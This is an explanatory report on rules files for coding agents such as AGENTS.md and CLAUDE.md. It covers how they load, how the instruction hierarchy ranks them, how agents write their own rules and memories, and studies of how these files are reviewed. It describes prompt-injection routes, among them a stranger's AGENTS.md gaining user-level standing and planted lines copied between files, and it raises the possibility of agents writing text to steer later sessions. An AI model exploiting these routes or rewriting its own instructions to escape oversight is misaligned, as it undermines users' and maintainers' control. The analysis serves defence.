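# Rules files for AI coding agents: hidden instructions and instructions the agents write themselves

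## What is a rules file, and why does a coding agent obey it?

A rules file is a plain-text file of standing instructions for a coding agent. It is stored in a software project under a fixed name, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules, and the agent's software loads it each time the agent starts work there. Developers use it to record how to build and test the project, which conventions the code follows and what the agent should leave alone. Researchers also use the terms "instruction file", "context file" and "memory file", usually for the same thing.

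A coding agent is a language model run by software that lets it read and edit files and run commands to finish a programming task. The model only takes in and produces text. The agent software, often called the harness, accesses the files and runs the commands. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor are widely used coding agents.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex CLI runs. The software combines the user's request and other material into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something, such as run a command or open a file. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. A single user request can take hundreds of rounds.

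A model's context is all the text it receives, and a session is one run of the agent. Each new session starts with an empty context, so the agent loses whatever it worked out about a project, such as an unusual test set-up, unless someone wrote it down where the software will find it. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, contrasts agents with human contributors, who learn a project's norms from reviewers' comments; an agent often starts without that history, so projects write the norms down for it. Claude Code also has auto memory, a set of notes that the model writes for itself and the software loads in later sessions.

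### The formats

Most tools share a format called AGENTS.md. It is ordinary Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) and has no required fields. The short sample on the AGENTS.md website has a few commands for installing and testing the project and some style rules, such as single quotes and no semicolons. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) adds where the relevant code is, which files need special handling and what must be true before a change counts as complete. The format grew out of work by several makers of coding agents. OpenAI then gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that OpenAI set up with Anthropic and the payments company Block.

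CLAUDE.md is Anthropic's equivalent of AGENTS.md for Claude Code. Before version 2.1.277, which Anthropic published on 18 September 2026, Claude Code did not load AGENTS.md, and developers who wanted one set of instructions for every tool had to link the two files. By default, according to Anthropic, Claude Code now loads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the folder where the agent starts or in any folder above it. A private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md switches off the team's shared instructions for their own sessions unless they also change a setting.

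Cursor originally read its rules from a single file, `.cursorrules`, but has since deprecated it in favour of a folder, `.cursor/rules`. Each file in the folder starts with a short header that sets when its text enters the context: in every session, when the agent works on files that match a pattern, when the model judges the rule relevant from its description, or when the user names it. Cursor also loads AGENTS.md. The product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026, but *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the underlying agent software is the same.

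### How several files combine

A coding agent usually starts a session with more than one rules file, because developers keep personal instructions for all their projects and each project has its own. The table is based on Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and Cursor's *Rules*. The conflict rule for Claude Code comes from Anthropic's current documentation.

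| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| User level, all projects | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` | Rules in the user's account, or files in `~/.cursor/rules` |
| Project level | `CLAUDE.md` or `.claude/CLAUDE.md`, plus files in `.claude/rules/` | `AGENTS.md` in the project's top folder and in folders below it | Files in `.cursor/rules`, or `AGENTS.md` |
| When two lines conflict | The model may follow either | The line nearer the working folder prevails | Team rules prevail over project rules, and project rules over user rules |

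Claude Code loads the broadest file first, starting with an organisation's centrally managed CLAUDE.md, then the user's, then the project's. Within a project it works down the folder tree, so an agent that starts in `foo/bar/` receives `foo/CLAUDE.md` and then `foo/bar/CLAUDE.md`. Files in deeper folders load only when the agent opens or edits something there.

A rules file can also import other files. A line in CLAUDE.md such as `@docs/git-instructions.md` makes Claude Code insert that file's full text, and the inserted file can import others, to a depth of four. Someone who opens only the top-level file may therefore see a small part of what the model receives. The first time a project's file tries to import something from outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the user for approval, because other people may have written the import. A rules file can also contain text that the model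 doesn't receive, because Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments, which maintainers use for notes to each other.

Codex CLI reads at most one rules file per folder, from the project's top folder down to the working folder, and stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, a limit users can raise. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file of up to 4 MiB in full at launch, but Anthropic advises staying under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably.

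In all three products, the software decides which files load. Codex CLI skips an AGENTS.md if a file named AGENTS.override.md is in the same directory. But once two files have loaded, the software joins their texts, and the conflict rules in the table's last row mostly describe how the model can be expected to handle the combined text. OpenAI says the nearer file prevails in Codex CLI because its text comes later in the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that when instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

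### What the model receives

The text in a context is divided into messages, each labeled with its source. In Claude Code, the messages appear in the following order.

1. The system prompt, which Anthropic writes, sets out the agent's general behaviour.
2. A user message, which the software inserts without the user typing anything, contains the rules files.
3. The developer's actual request follows, also as a user message.
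4. Tool output accumulates from then on. When the agent opens a source file, the code arrives here.

Claude Code puts a preamble before the rules files in the inserted message. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces this preamble, which ends with the sentence "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written."

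Anthropic's documentation for users, by contrast, describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially where instructions are vague or conflict. The two texts are compatible. The preamble is a request to the model, in the strongest terms available, while the documentation warns developers that it is only a request, because no part of the program checks whether the model complied. For a restriction that has to hold whatever the model decides, Anthropic points developers to permission settings, which the software enforces, and to hooks, which are commands that the software runs at fixed moments in a session.

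Codex CLI wraps AGENTS.md more plainly, in a user message with the heading "AGENTS.md instructions for", followed by the project's path, and the file's text inside a tag named INSTRUCTIONS. According to Bolin, the model first receives a system message, the definitions of its tools, OpenAI's own instructions for the model and a note on which folders the agent may write to. It then receives the rules file, a short message with the current folder and the type of command line in use, and finally the developer's request.

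Codex CLI adds nothing comparable to the capital letters in Claude Code's preamble, but in Xu and Wu's experiment it followed outdated rules files at least as readily as Claude Code did. An agent can therefore be highly obedient without such wording, and the capital letters are probably not what makes Claude Code obey. The two agents ran different models, however, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

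The files also outlast the conversation. When a long session nears the context limit, the software replaces the earlier exchanges with a summary. Claude Code then reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk into the context. An instruction that the developer only typed into the conversation may get lost in the summary, so Anthropic suggests moving it into CLAUDE.md.

### Why the file outranks the code

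Developers of language models train them to rank what they receive by its source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) credits the idea, the instruction hierarchy, to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues: when instructions conflict, the model should obey the one whose source has more authority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual ordering as

$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool},$$

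where "history" is the earlier conversation and the sign $\succ$ means "takes precedence over". OpenAI has its own version, the Chain of Command, under which every instruction has an authority level, as the company sets out in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

The main reason for putting tool output last is prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it so that the model follows it against the user's wishes. Suppose a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent opens an email from a stranger asking for those details. The model will leak them if it treats the email as an order, but not if it treats it as information about what the stranger wants. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, gives adherence to the chain of command as the remedy for malicious instructions hidden in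 a website.

This ordering matters when a project's rules file and code disagree. Xu and Wu give the example of a team that switched from Python's `print` function to its logging system for progress messages but left the line "Use print() for progress messages" in CLAUDE.md. An agent starting work on the project receives this line in a user message. It then opens the source files, which all use logging, and receives them as tool output. Because the model has learned to prioritize user messages over tool output, it writes `print`.

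Part of the problem is that the team phrased a description of the code as a command. The description was accurate when they wrote it, but the code has since changed and nobody updated the line. A developer who joined the team would probably see logging everywhere and conclude that the file was out of date. A model trained on the hierarchy ranks evidence from the source files below the rules file, so the training that protects the agent from a malicious web page also keeps that evidence from overriding the outdated line.

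This explanation is plausible and fits how both products assemble the context, but Xu and Wu did not run the most direct test, which would compare the same rules file delivered as a user message and as tool output. The hierarchy is also firmer in some models than in others. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting system and user instructions about format, wording and style. Some models favoured the system instructions, some favoured the user instructions, and for others the channel made no difference. Within the Gemma-4 family, the system instructions' advantage grew with model size. These results concern the ranking of system over user instructions, whereas a rules file's effect on the code depends on the ranking of user messages over tool output. They are still a reason not to assume that every model ranks its inputs as its developers intended.

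The hierarchy is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* points out that model developers fix the source labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels. A developer's personal file, the project's file, everything these import and the request the developer has just typed all reach the model with the same label, "user". According to the AGENTS.md website, an explicit request in the chat overrides any file. This is a sensible convention, and models may well have learned it, but the labels don't help enforce it.

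A further consequence, more important for security, is that the same text can rank differently depending on how it reaches the model. If the agent opens AGENTS.md with its file-reading tool, the contents arrive as tool output, which ranks lowest. If the software loads the file at the start of the session because of its name and place in the folder tree, the contents arrive as a user message, which ranks higher. A developer who downloads a stranger's project and starts an agent in it can therefore unintentionally give the stranger's AGENTS.md the same standing as their own requests. The defence against injected text does not apply, because it treats this text as coming from the user.

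### How common the files are

The best count comes from Zarzycki, who on 16 October 2026 listed every public repository on GitHub (a repository is a project's files and their recorded history) that met three conditions. Each had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, had changed within the previous 90 days, and was written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. Of these 22,854 repositories, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in the top folder. The share rose with popularity, from 23.2% in the least-starred tier to 59.6% in the most-starred, though that top tier has only 89 repositories. The share also varied widely by language, with such a file in 40.8% of TypeScript projects and 13.0% of C projects.

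Of the 2,388 repositories that had both files, 1,540 used CLAUDE.md only to refer the agent to AGENTS.md, and just 598 kept separate content in each. New adopters have also shifted toward AGENTS.md. Nearly three quarters of them started with CLAUDE.md from January to August 2025, but only about one in six has since May 2026.

The median combined length of a repository's instructions was 818 words, but a tenth of repositories had fewer than 163 words and a tenth had more than 3,010. On average, a little over half of the statements were rules, about 30% were descriptions of the project, and the rest were pointers and bare commands. Language models classified the statements, and a human reviewer agreed with them on what was a description and what was a rule in more than four cases out of five. A good part of a typical file therefore consists of claims about the code that a later change can make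 false. Some rules, like the one about `print`, also implicitly describe the code and can become outdated in the same way.

The census covers popular public projects and counts only files in the top folder. It cannot show how common the files are in companies' private code, or how often an agent loads the files the census found.

Unwanted text can get into a rules file in three ways. An attacker may plant it. An agent or a person may write it in good faith, but it is mistaken or becomes wrong when the code changes. An agent might also write it to steer later sessions. The software delivers the text to the model the same way in each case, without indicating which of these happened.

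## How much of these files do the agents write themselves?

In Zarzycki's census, 41.7% of the popular GitHub projects with a rules file had at least one recorded change to that file that names a coding agent in its message or author field. This shows that agents often contribute to the files, but not how much of the text they wrote. Claude Code writes its own auto memory, and it also writes to CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's documentation describes as written by the developer. It has a command that drafts CLAUDE.md, and it edits the file whenever the developer asks.

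The table lists ways that text no developer on the project typed can become a standing instruction. It includes GitHub Copilot, a family of coding agents from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects in the census. The entries draw on Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, OpenAI's *Best practices* as of June, OpenAI's *Memories* as of May, and GitHub's *Copilot Memory*. Version control is the recorded history of a project's files, shared by everyone working on the project, and a commit is one saved change in that history.

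| Route | What triggers it | Where the text goes | In version control? | Loaded in later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/init` command | The developer types it | `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` | Yes, once someone commits it | Claude Code: the whole file, up to 4 MiB. Codex CLI: up to 32 KiB for all files together |
| Requested edit | The developer asks for it | The rules file | Yes, once someone commits it | As above |
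| Rule about updating the file | The agent, when it applies the rule | The rules file | Yes, once someone commits it | As above |
| Framework's block | The framework's own software | The rules file | Yes, once someone commits it | As above |
| Claude Code auto memory | The model, or a developer who says "remember" | A folder under `~/.claude/projects/` | No | First 200 lines or 25 KB of an index; other notes when the model opens them |
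| Codex memories | The software, after a session goes idle | `~/.codex/memories/` | No | OpenAI gives no figure |
| Copilot Memory | The agent, as it works | Storage on GitHub, outside the project's files | No | Facts that bear on the task and still match the code |

### Drafts and edits on request

When a developer types `/init` in Claude Code, the agent explores the project and writes a CLAUDE.md with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. If the file already exists, the agent suggests improvements instead of overwriting it. The same command in Codex CLI drafts an AGENTS.md in the current folder. OpenAI advises developers to edit the draft until it matches how their team works, and Anthropic advises them to add what Claude wouldn't discover on its own. These drafts mostly describe the project as it was when they were written, so they are especially likely to go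 out of date.

Claude Code's `/init` also reads Cursor's rules and Copilot's instruction file and works the relevant parts into the new CLAUDE.md. A separate command, `/import`, appends a one-time copy of another agent's instruction file. An old line written for Cursor can therefore end up in Claude Code's instructions, and later corrections to the original won't reach the copy. A line that an attacker planted in the original could be copied too.

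Developers can also ask for additions during ordinary work, and in Claude Code the wording of the request affects where the addition is saved. If a developer says "Add this to CLAUDE.md", Claude edits the project's shared file, but if they say "Remember that the API tests require a local Redis instance", it saves a note in auto memory, which stays on that developer's machine. Developers may not realise that their wording affects whether the whole team gets the instruction or only they do. Cursor's project rules are ordinary files in the project, so its agent can edit them with the same tools it uses on the code.

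Anthropic suggests that developers add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. In the same situation, OpenAI suggests asking Codex for a retrospective and then updating AGENTS.md. The developer notices the problem, but the agent diagnoses it and may well write the new rule. OpenAI also recommends scheduled runs in which Codex reviews recent sessions, summarises what repeatedly went wrong and improves the instructions. A person sets up the schedule and the prompt, but need not be present when the agent chooses what to change.

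### How a correction becomes a general rule

A correction usually concerns one case, but a line in a rules file applies to every session that loads it. When the agent writes the line, it also decides how far to generalise the correction. The following example is invented.

In session 1, a developer at an online shop asks the agent for tests of the checkout page, and the agent writes one that contacts the payment company's live service. Each run charges a real card. The developer tells the agent not to call the payment service in these tests and to add that to CLAUDE.md. The agent writes: "Never call external services in tests. Always use mocks." (A mock is a stand-in that returns a prepared answer.) The rule works for the next seven sessions, which are all about the shop's own pages.

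In session 9 a colleague hears that the payment company has changed the format of its replies, and asks the agent to test whether the shop can still read them. The agent could use the company's practice service, which charges nobody, but it follows CLAUDE.md and tests against a mock that returns a reply in the old format. The test passes, which wrongly suggests to the colleague that the shop can read the new replies.

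Nobody acted in bad faith, and the rule was right for the checkout tests. But the line in the file omits that the correction was about those particular tests and that the reason for it was the real charges, both of which were clear in session 1. If the line had included the reason, the agent in session 9 would have had grounds to treat the practice service as an exception.

Such omissions are common. In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of directives (statements that require, forbid, recommend or permit something) had no stated reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any of them. A later session will therefore usually have the rule without the reason for it. These figures cover lines written by people as well as by agents, so they don't show that agents are worse at recording reasons.

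The developer's wording also mattered. If they had said "remember this" without mentioning CLAUDE.md, the rule would have gone into their own auto memory, and the colleague's session would never have loaded it.

### Notes that nobody asked for

With auto memory, Claude Code saves notes without being asked. The feature is on by default when Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, and the model selects what to save based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation. Anthropic lists four kinds of note: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, project decisions and deadlines, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker.

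In June 2026, Anthropic listed build commands, debugging insights and architecture notes as typical of what Claude saved. By November, its documentation described Claude as skipping anything it could derive from the code, including architecture, file paths and debugging fixes. If Claude keeps to this, it no longer saves many of the notes that a change in the code would make false. It still saves preferences and decisions, but an agent often can't check these against the code, because the code contains no evidence either way.

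Each project's memory folder has an index, MEMORY.md, and a separate file for each note. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. The note files enter the context only when the model opens them with its ordinary file tools, so their text arrives as tool output. If the index grows past a limit, the software still saves it but returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it, because the excess won't load next time. The model may then merge or drop entries, again choosing what future sessions will start with.

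Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files until the developer or Claude edits or deletes them. A developer who finds a puzzling note in them months later may have no transcript to explain it. Claude Code displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it writes notes, and the command `/memory` opens the memory folder. Colleagues see neither the message nor the folder, because by default the folder is outside the project.

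Codex has a similar feature, but as of May 2026 it was off by default, and at launch OpenAI didn't offer it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Codex writes these memories only after a session has been idle for a while, when the developer may have moved on to something else. A model extracts useful information from the session, and Codex then consolidates it with the existing memories. OpenAI describes the files as generated state, discourages developers from relying on hand edits to control them, and recommends keeping rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md. An optional setting excludes sessions that used web search or other external tools, which closes one path for a stranger's text to reach the memory files.

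Copilot Memory differs from both because part of it is shared across the whole project. It stores preferences, which apply only to one user, and facts about a repository, which all its contributors can see. Pro and Pro+ subscribers have had it on by default since March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announced in May that the prompt asking permission to store an entry now states which kind it is.

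One agent's note can therefore guide another agent working for someone else. In an example from GitHub (2026), Copilot's code-review agent learns the format of a project's log files, and the command-line agent later uses that knowledge to find the right log for a developer tracking down a bug.

GitHub limits what can enter Copilot's memory and how long it stays there. Only the actions of users with permission to change the repository can create a repository fact. Each fact has citations to the code that supports it, and Copilot checks them against the current version of the code before using the fact. Unused entries disappear after 28 days, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. Claude Code's notes can carry the date of their last change but don't expire.

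The citation check works better for descriptions than for rules, because a rule can match the code it came from and still be wrong for the next task. If a project's log format changes, the cited code will no longer match the stored fact, so the check can catch the error. But the rule about mocks from the invented example might well pass, because every existing checkout test uses a mock and would count as support.

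Some personal assistants can change even more of their own instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw can rewrite all the files that set out how they operate, including AGENTS.md.

### Rules about the rules file

A rules file can include an instruction to keep the file up to date. Once the developer has approved this, the agent may edit the file in any later session without being asked again.

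It is hard to say how common such instructions are. Zarzycki found that 44.3% of repositories have at least one rule about the instruction files themselves, or 52.7% when rules are classified by what they govern instead of by topic. But Zarzycki breaks down only four subjects by what their rules require: pull-request descriptions, commit messages, test writing and code review. A rule about the instruction files might require the agent to record new conventions, but it might equally forbid edits without permission or require that CLAUDE.md stay a pointer to AGENTS.md, so 44.3% can't be taken as the share of projects whose agents update their own instructions.

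The percentage is also imprecise because language models assigned the statements' subjects. In a check of 60 statements, a human reviewer agreed with the models only 32–37% of the time.

Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, come somewhat closer to an answer. They classified the sections of 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories where coding agents had submitted changes. One of their categories, "Maintenance / when to update", appeared in 39.7% of CLAUDE.md files, 36.6% of AGENTS.md files, 26.8% of Copilot instruction files and 3.1% of `.cursorrules` files, of which there were only 65. People did the classifying here, and two of them agreed well on a sample of 400 files. The category's name doesn't show who is supposed to do the updating, or whether every section in it is about the instruction file.

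For example, DataHub's *AI Agent Instructions*, an AGENTS.md for a data-publishing service, has the agent copy the file into the folder of every new dataset so that future sessions start with context. However, correcting the original doesn't update the copies already made.

### Text from frameworks and other projects

Software tools, rather than the project's developers or its agent, write some of the text in these files. For example, a software framework, which is ready-made code that a project builds on, may add a block of instructions. Zarzycki identified these blocks by the markers that the tools put around them and found them in 93 repositories, or 1.6% of those with instructions. The development server of Next.js, a framework for websites, wrote the blocks in 44 of them. Its block contains a warning that the framework's interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data.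 Turborepo, Nx, Laravel Boost and the issue tracker beads insert similar blocks.

The Next.js warning is useful because a model may have learned an older version of the framework. But starting a development server, which has no obvious connection to the agent, can add the warning, and later sessions load it with the same standing as the developer's own rules. The people who wrote it work on the framework and may never have seen the project.

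In 3.4% of cases, the files contained a paragraph that was also in files belonging to at least two other owners, word for word. About half of these also had generator text or a tool's block, which would explain some of the overlap. One set of behavioural guidelines for coding agents appeared in 32 projects.

### What the commit history shows

Zarzycki looked for traces of agents in the text of the files and in their commit history. Zarzycki's census counts a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together as one instruction set. A commit counts as AI-marked if its message or its author's email address contains a coding agent's signature.

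| Trace | Instruction sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text typical of an `/init` command | 948 of 5,998 | 15.8% |
| The first commit is AI-marked | 1,054 of 5,942 | 17.7% |
| A later commit is AI-marked | 2,163 of 5,942 | 36.4% |
| At least one AI-marked commit | 2,475 of 5,942 | 41.7% |

The second and fourth rows differ by the 1,421 instruction sets that began without an AI-marked commit and acquired one later. Agents therefore appear to edit existing files more often than they create them. Of the 106,279 commits that touched the files, 24.5% were AI-marked. Shanto and colleagues also found edits to 448 instruction files in a separate collection of pull requests from coding agents.

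The `/init` figure mainly counts files started with Claude Code, whose command writes a standard opening line. Zarzycki found that line word for word in 692 instruction sets. Codex's command leaves only a typical set of headings, which appeared in 146, and other tools leave nothing recognisable. Developers can remove the trace by rewriting the opening line, or keep the line and replace everything below it. Developers or agents had edited 82.4% of the files with such a signature since their creation, so the signature is evidence of how a file began but only weak evidence of what it contains now.

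The AI-marked commits undercount the agents' involvement. A commit is marked only if the tool or a person adds a marker, and tools differ in whether they do so by default. Among projects with any AI-marked commit in their latest hundred, 88.0% had one from Claude, probably because Claude Code routinely signs its commits as well as because it is popular. Of the repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting an AI, so an agent that follows those rules leaves no marker when it edits the rules file. The count also misses commits made before a file was renamed, and it excludes auto memory, which isn't part of the repository.

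The markers set a minimum for the number of commits in which an agent took part, but not for how much of the text it wrote, so agents may have written less than 24.5% of the text. A marker applies to a whole commit, which may combine an agent's code changes with a paragraph that the developer typed into CLAUDE.md. Many developers also have the agent make their commits, and the agent may then sign one in which the developer wrote every word of the rules file. Conversely, a developer can paste in an agent's draft and commit it under their own name. The commit history often doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote a particular line.

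## Does anyone review what goes into the file?

Before a person reviews a code change, a compiler can reject invalid code and tests can catch wrong results, but neither checks whether the statements in a rules file are true. If someone adds "Run the tests with `make check`" to a project that has no such command, the file still loads and the agent still receives the instruction.

Contradictions get through in the same way. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in different rules files and found that 16.1% gave differing guidance. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Some of these differences may be deliberate, but no build step flags the accidental ones.

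The main check is therefore review, in which another person or an AI tool reads a change and comments on it. On GitHub, this usually happens in a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss before it is merged into the project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) call review the "only quality gate" for these files.

A program can check some lines, so that is slightly too strong. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of rules files and estimated how many an observer could check from the files an agent produces. A language model put the share at 44.0%, but it was only 27.7% in a sample that a person checked. An observer can't check "Run the linter", for instance, because running it leaves no trace in the code. The researchers turned 4,123 instructions into working scripts,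 but each script tests whether an agent obeyed a rule, not whether the rule is right. If CLAUDE.md still requires `print` after the team has moved to logging, the script will pass whenever the agent uses `print`.

Missing files are easier to catch because, as *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) points out, a program can detect a path that no longer exists without deciding whether the rules file or the code is right. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) suggests checking paths and stated dependency rules at every commit. But projects broke many of those dependency rules from the first day, so a checker would have to allow exceptions. No such program can detect that a rule is unnecessary or that it is too broad, as the invented rule about mocks was.

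### How Yang, He and Zhou measured review

Yang and colleagues started with about 460,000 commits that touched AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, `.cursorrules` and similar files, including SKILL.md, which contains instructions for a particular kind of task. They matched these commits to pull requests in GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, and kept those with at least one comment from someone other than the author. This left 2,870 pull requests in 2,246 repositories, dated from February 2021 to April 2026.

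They counted a change as AI-written or AI-assisted only if there was explicit evidence: a line that a tool such as Claude Code adds to its work, a bot account, or an admission such as "vibe-coded". They counted all other changes as human. By this count, AI wrote or helped with 963 of the changes (33.6%). This is a minimum, like the number of AI-marked commits in Zarzycki's census, because people can use AI without leaving such evidence. A separate program sorted the reviewers into people, AI reviewers and other tools, with 95.3% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample of 300 accounts.

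Comments then had to be both relevant and substantive. A comment was relevant if it concerned the changed rules file, usually because the reviewer had attached it to a line in that file. A bare approval also counted as relevant if the pull request changed only rules files. A relevant comment was substantive if it raised at least one concern about the change. The coders saw the comments and the change but not the reviewers' names. They agreed closely on whether a comment raised a concern (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less closely on which concern it was (0.72 on average).

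### How much review the changes received

Reviewers often had little to help them judge the rules file. In 1,979 of the pull requests (69.0%), it arrived with other files, most often code. And 1,925 (67.1%) only added instructions, usually in a new file with no earlier version to compare it with.

The percentages in the table are shares of each row's pull requests.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Any comment on the rules file | At least one concern about it |
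|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 882 | 411 (46.6%) | 242 (27.4%) |
| AI reviewers only | 484 | 337 (69.6%) | 194 (40.1%) |
| People and AI reviewers | 530 | 446 (84.2%) | 353 (66.6%) |
| Other tools only | 257 | 6 (2.3%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| No effective reviewer | 717 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,870 | 1,200 (41.8%) | 792 (27.6%) |

Yang and colleagues report that 71.9% of pull requests had no substantive review. Their table implies 72.4%, because if 792 pull requests had such a review, 2,078 did not. The difference is about 14 pull requests and doesn't affect the argument.

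A third of the sample, 949 pull requests, had comments on other matters but none on the rules file. Earlier studies would have counted these as reviewed. In 417 cases, AI wrote or helped with the change and also reviewed it, and in 148 of those an AI was the only reviewer. Comments on the rules file often had little substance. Among people's comments, 18.9% were bare approvals such as "LGTM" (looks good to me), and 39.5% of the AI reviewers' comments summarised the change without judging it.

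The 72.4% includes any sound rule that a maintainer read carefully and approved without comment, because only an objection or a suggestion counts as substantive. It is therefore not the share of changes that nobody read. Nobody knows how many of the 2,078 changes deserved an objection.

The sample probably understates the share of changes that get no substantive review, because it excludes pull requests with no comments from others. It also excludes direct commits, which a developer with the right permissions can add to a project without opening a pull request, and auto memory, which is stored outside the repository.

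Yang and colleagues' sample also contains more evidence about how rules files begin than about how they change. It has about 1.3 pull requests per repository, and 72.4% of the rules files in those pull requests were new. In Zarzycki's census, a project's instructions had gone through about 18 commits on average.

### Does ordinary code fare better?

Review rates for ordinary pull requests vary widely with the sample and with what counts as a review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that about 14% of merged pull requests written by people had no human review. For agents' pull requests, the share was over 50% in mid-2025 but fell to nearly the human level by early 2026. In the five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, 95% of people's pull requests and 89% of agents' received a review or comment from another account.

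Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that, in repositories where both people and AI agents open pull requests, 34.5% of people's pull requests and 28.9% of agents' had no review. AI alone reviewed more than half of the rest. Their counts imply that about 70% of each group had no human reviewer. In the rules-file sample, 51% had none, but that sample includes only pull requests with at least one comment, which lowers the figure. So pull requests that touch a rules file don't clearly get less human attention than others.

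The nearest comparison for substantive review is *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which inspected 364 merged pull requests from agents. Of these, 79.1% had no visible round of feedback and no commit from a reviewer. That is close to the 72.4% figure, but the study covers only merged changes by agents and defines engagement differently.

As a better control, Yang and colleagues could have counted how often the code files in the same 1,979 mixed pull requests drew a substantive comment, but they report no such figure. When a pull request changes five files, most of them may get no comment, whatever they contain. The evidence therefore shows that people seldom object to what goes into a rules file, but not that they neglect it more than the code next to it.

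The same silence may still matter more for a rules file. Unreviewed code has usually at least passed a compiler or some tests.

### What people and AI reviewers object to

Yang and colleagues sorted the concerns into 16 kinds. The table shows those that differ most between types of reviewer or matter most here. Each figure is a share of all the comments that type of reviewer made on the files.

| Concern | What the reviewer questions | People | AI reviewers |
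|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A needed rule, command or example is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Factual accuracy | A statement about the project is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Triviality | The text is obvious or useless | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Overreach | The rule should perhaps not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Staleness | The text was once true and no longer is | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Fabrication | The text refers to something that never existed | 1.5% | 0.3% |
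| Security | The text permits unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Consistency | The text conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Formatting | Spelling, grammar or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

Human reviewers' objections often depended on knowing the project. A reviewer at PrivateBin, a text-sharing service, pointed out that the repository had no `public` directory and guessed that the instruction came from the project's advice on secure set-up. At Jitsi Meet, a video-conferencing project, a reviewer thought a passage was useless because it "just lists dependencies". AI reviewers typically found errors such as the misspelling "multpile" or a link with the wrong capital letters, but they also caught real conflicts, such as a required version of Node.js that didn't match the project's own configuration.

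Both groups rarely raised security concerns, which made up under 2% of each group's comments. In one such comment, a person noticed that a project's permissions would let Claude run any `cat` command, which prints a file, and so read the file where the project keeps its secrets. With so few comments about security, review offers little protection against a planted instruction. A person reading the change also can't see text that the page doesn't display.

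People and AI reviewers also emphasize different things when reviewing ordinary code, though the pattern differs from the one for rules files. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) found that security accounted for 2.0% of the comments in a sample of 2,000 AI reviews, compared with 19.1% of comments by people. The AI reviews focused heavily on best practices.

In 109 of 139 cases (78%) where a person and an AI both reviewed an AI-written rules file, the AI missed at least one concern that the person raised. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the AI raised a valid concern that the person missed.

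### Can an AI reviewer find what people find?

Comments on GitHub show what AI reviewers tend to mention, but not what they could find if asked for a full review. Yang and colleagues tested what they could find with a benchmark built from the human comments. Two coders checked each concern against the project, the web, the replies and the author's later changes, and kept 1,962 concerns from 468 pull requests. The researchers could reconstruct 446 of these pull requests as they stood at the time of review, so the scores cover only the 1,912 concerns from those.

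Three coding agents then reviewed each change with access to the full repository but not the web: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Two human judges counted a concern as recovered only if they could quote a passage from the AI's review that raised the same concern in the same direction. The wording and the proposed fix could differ.

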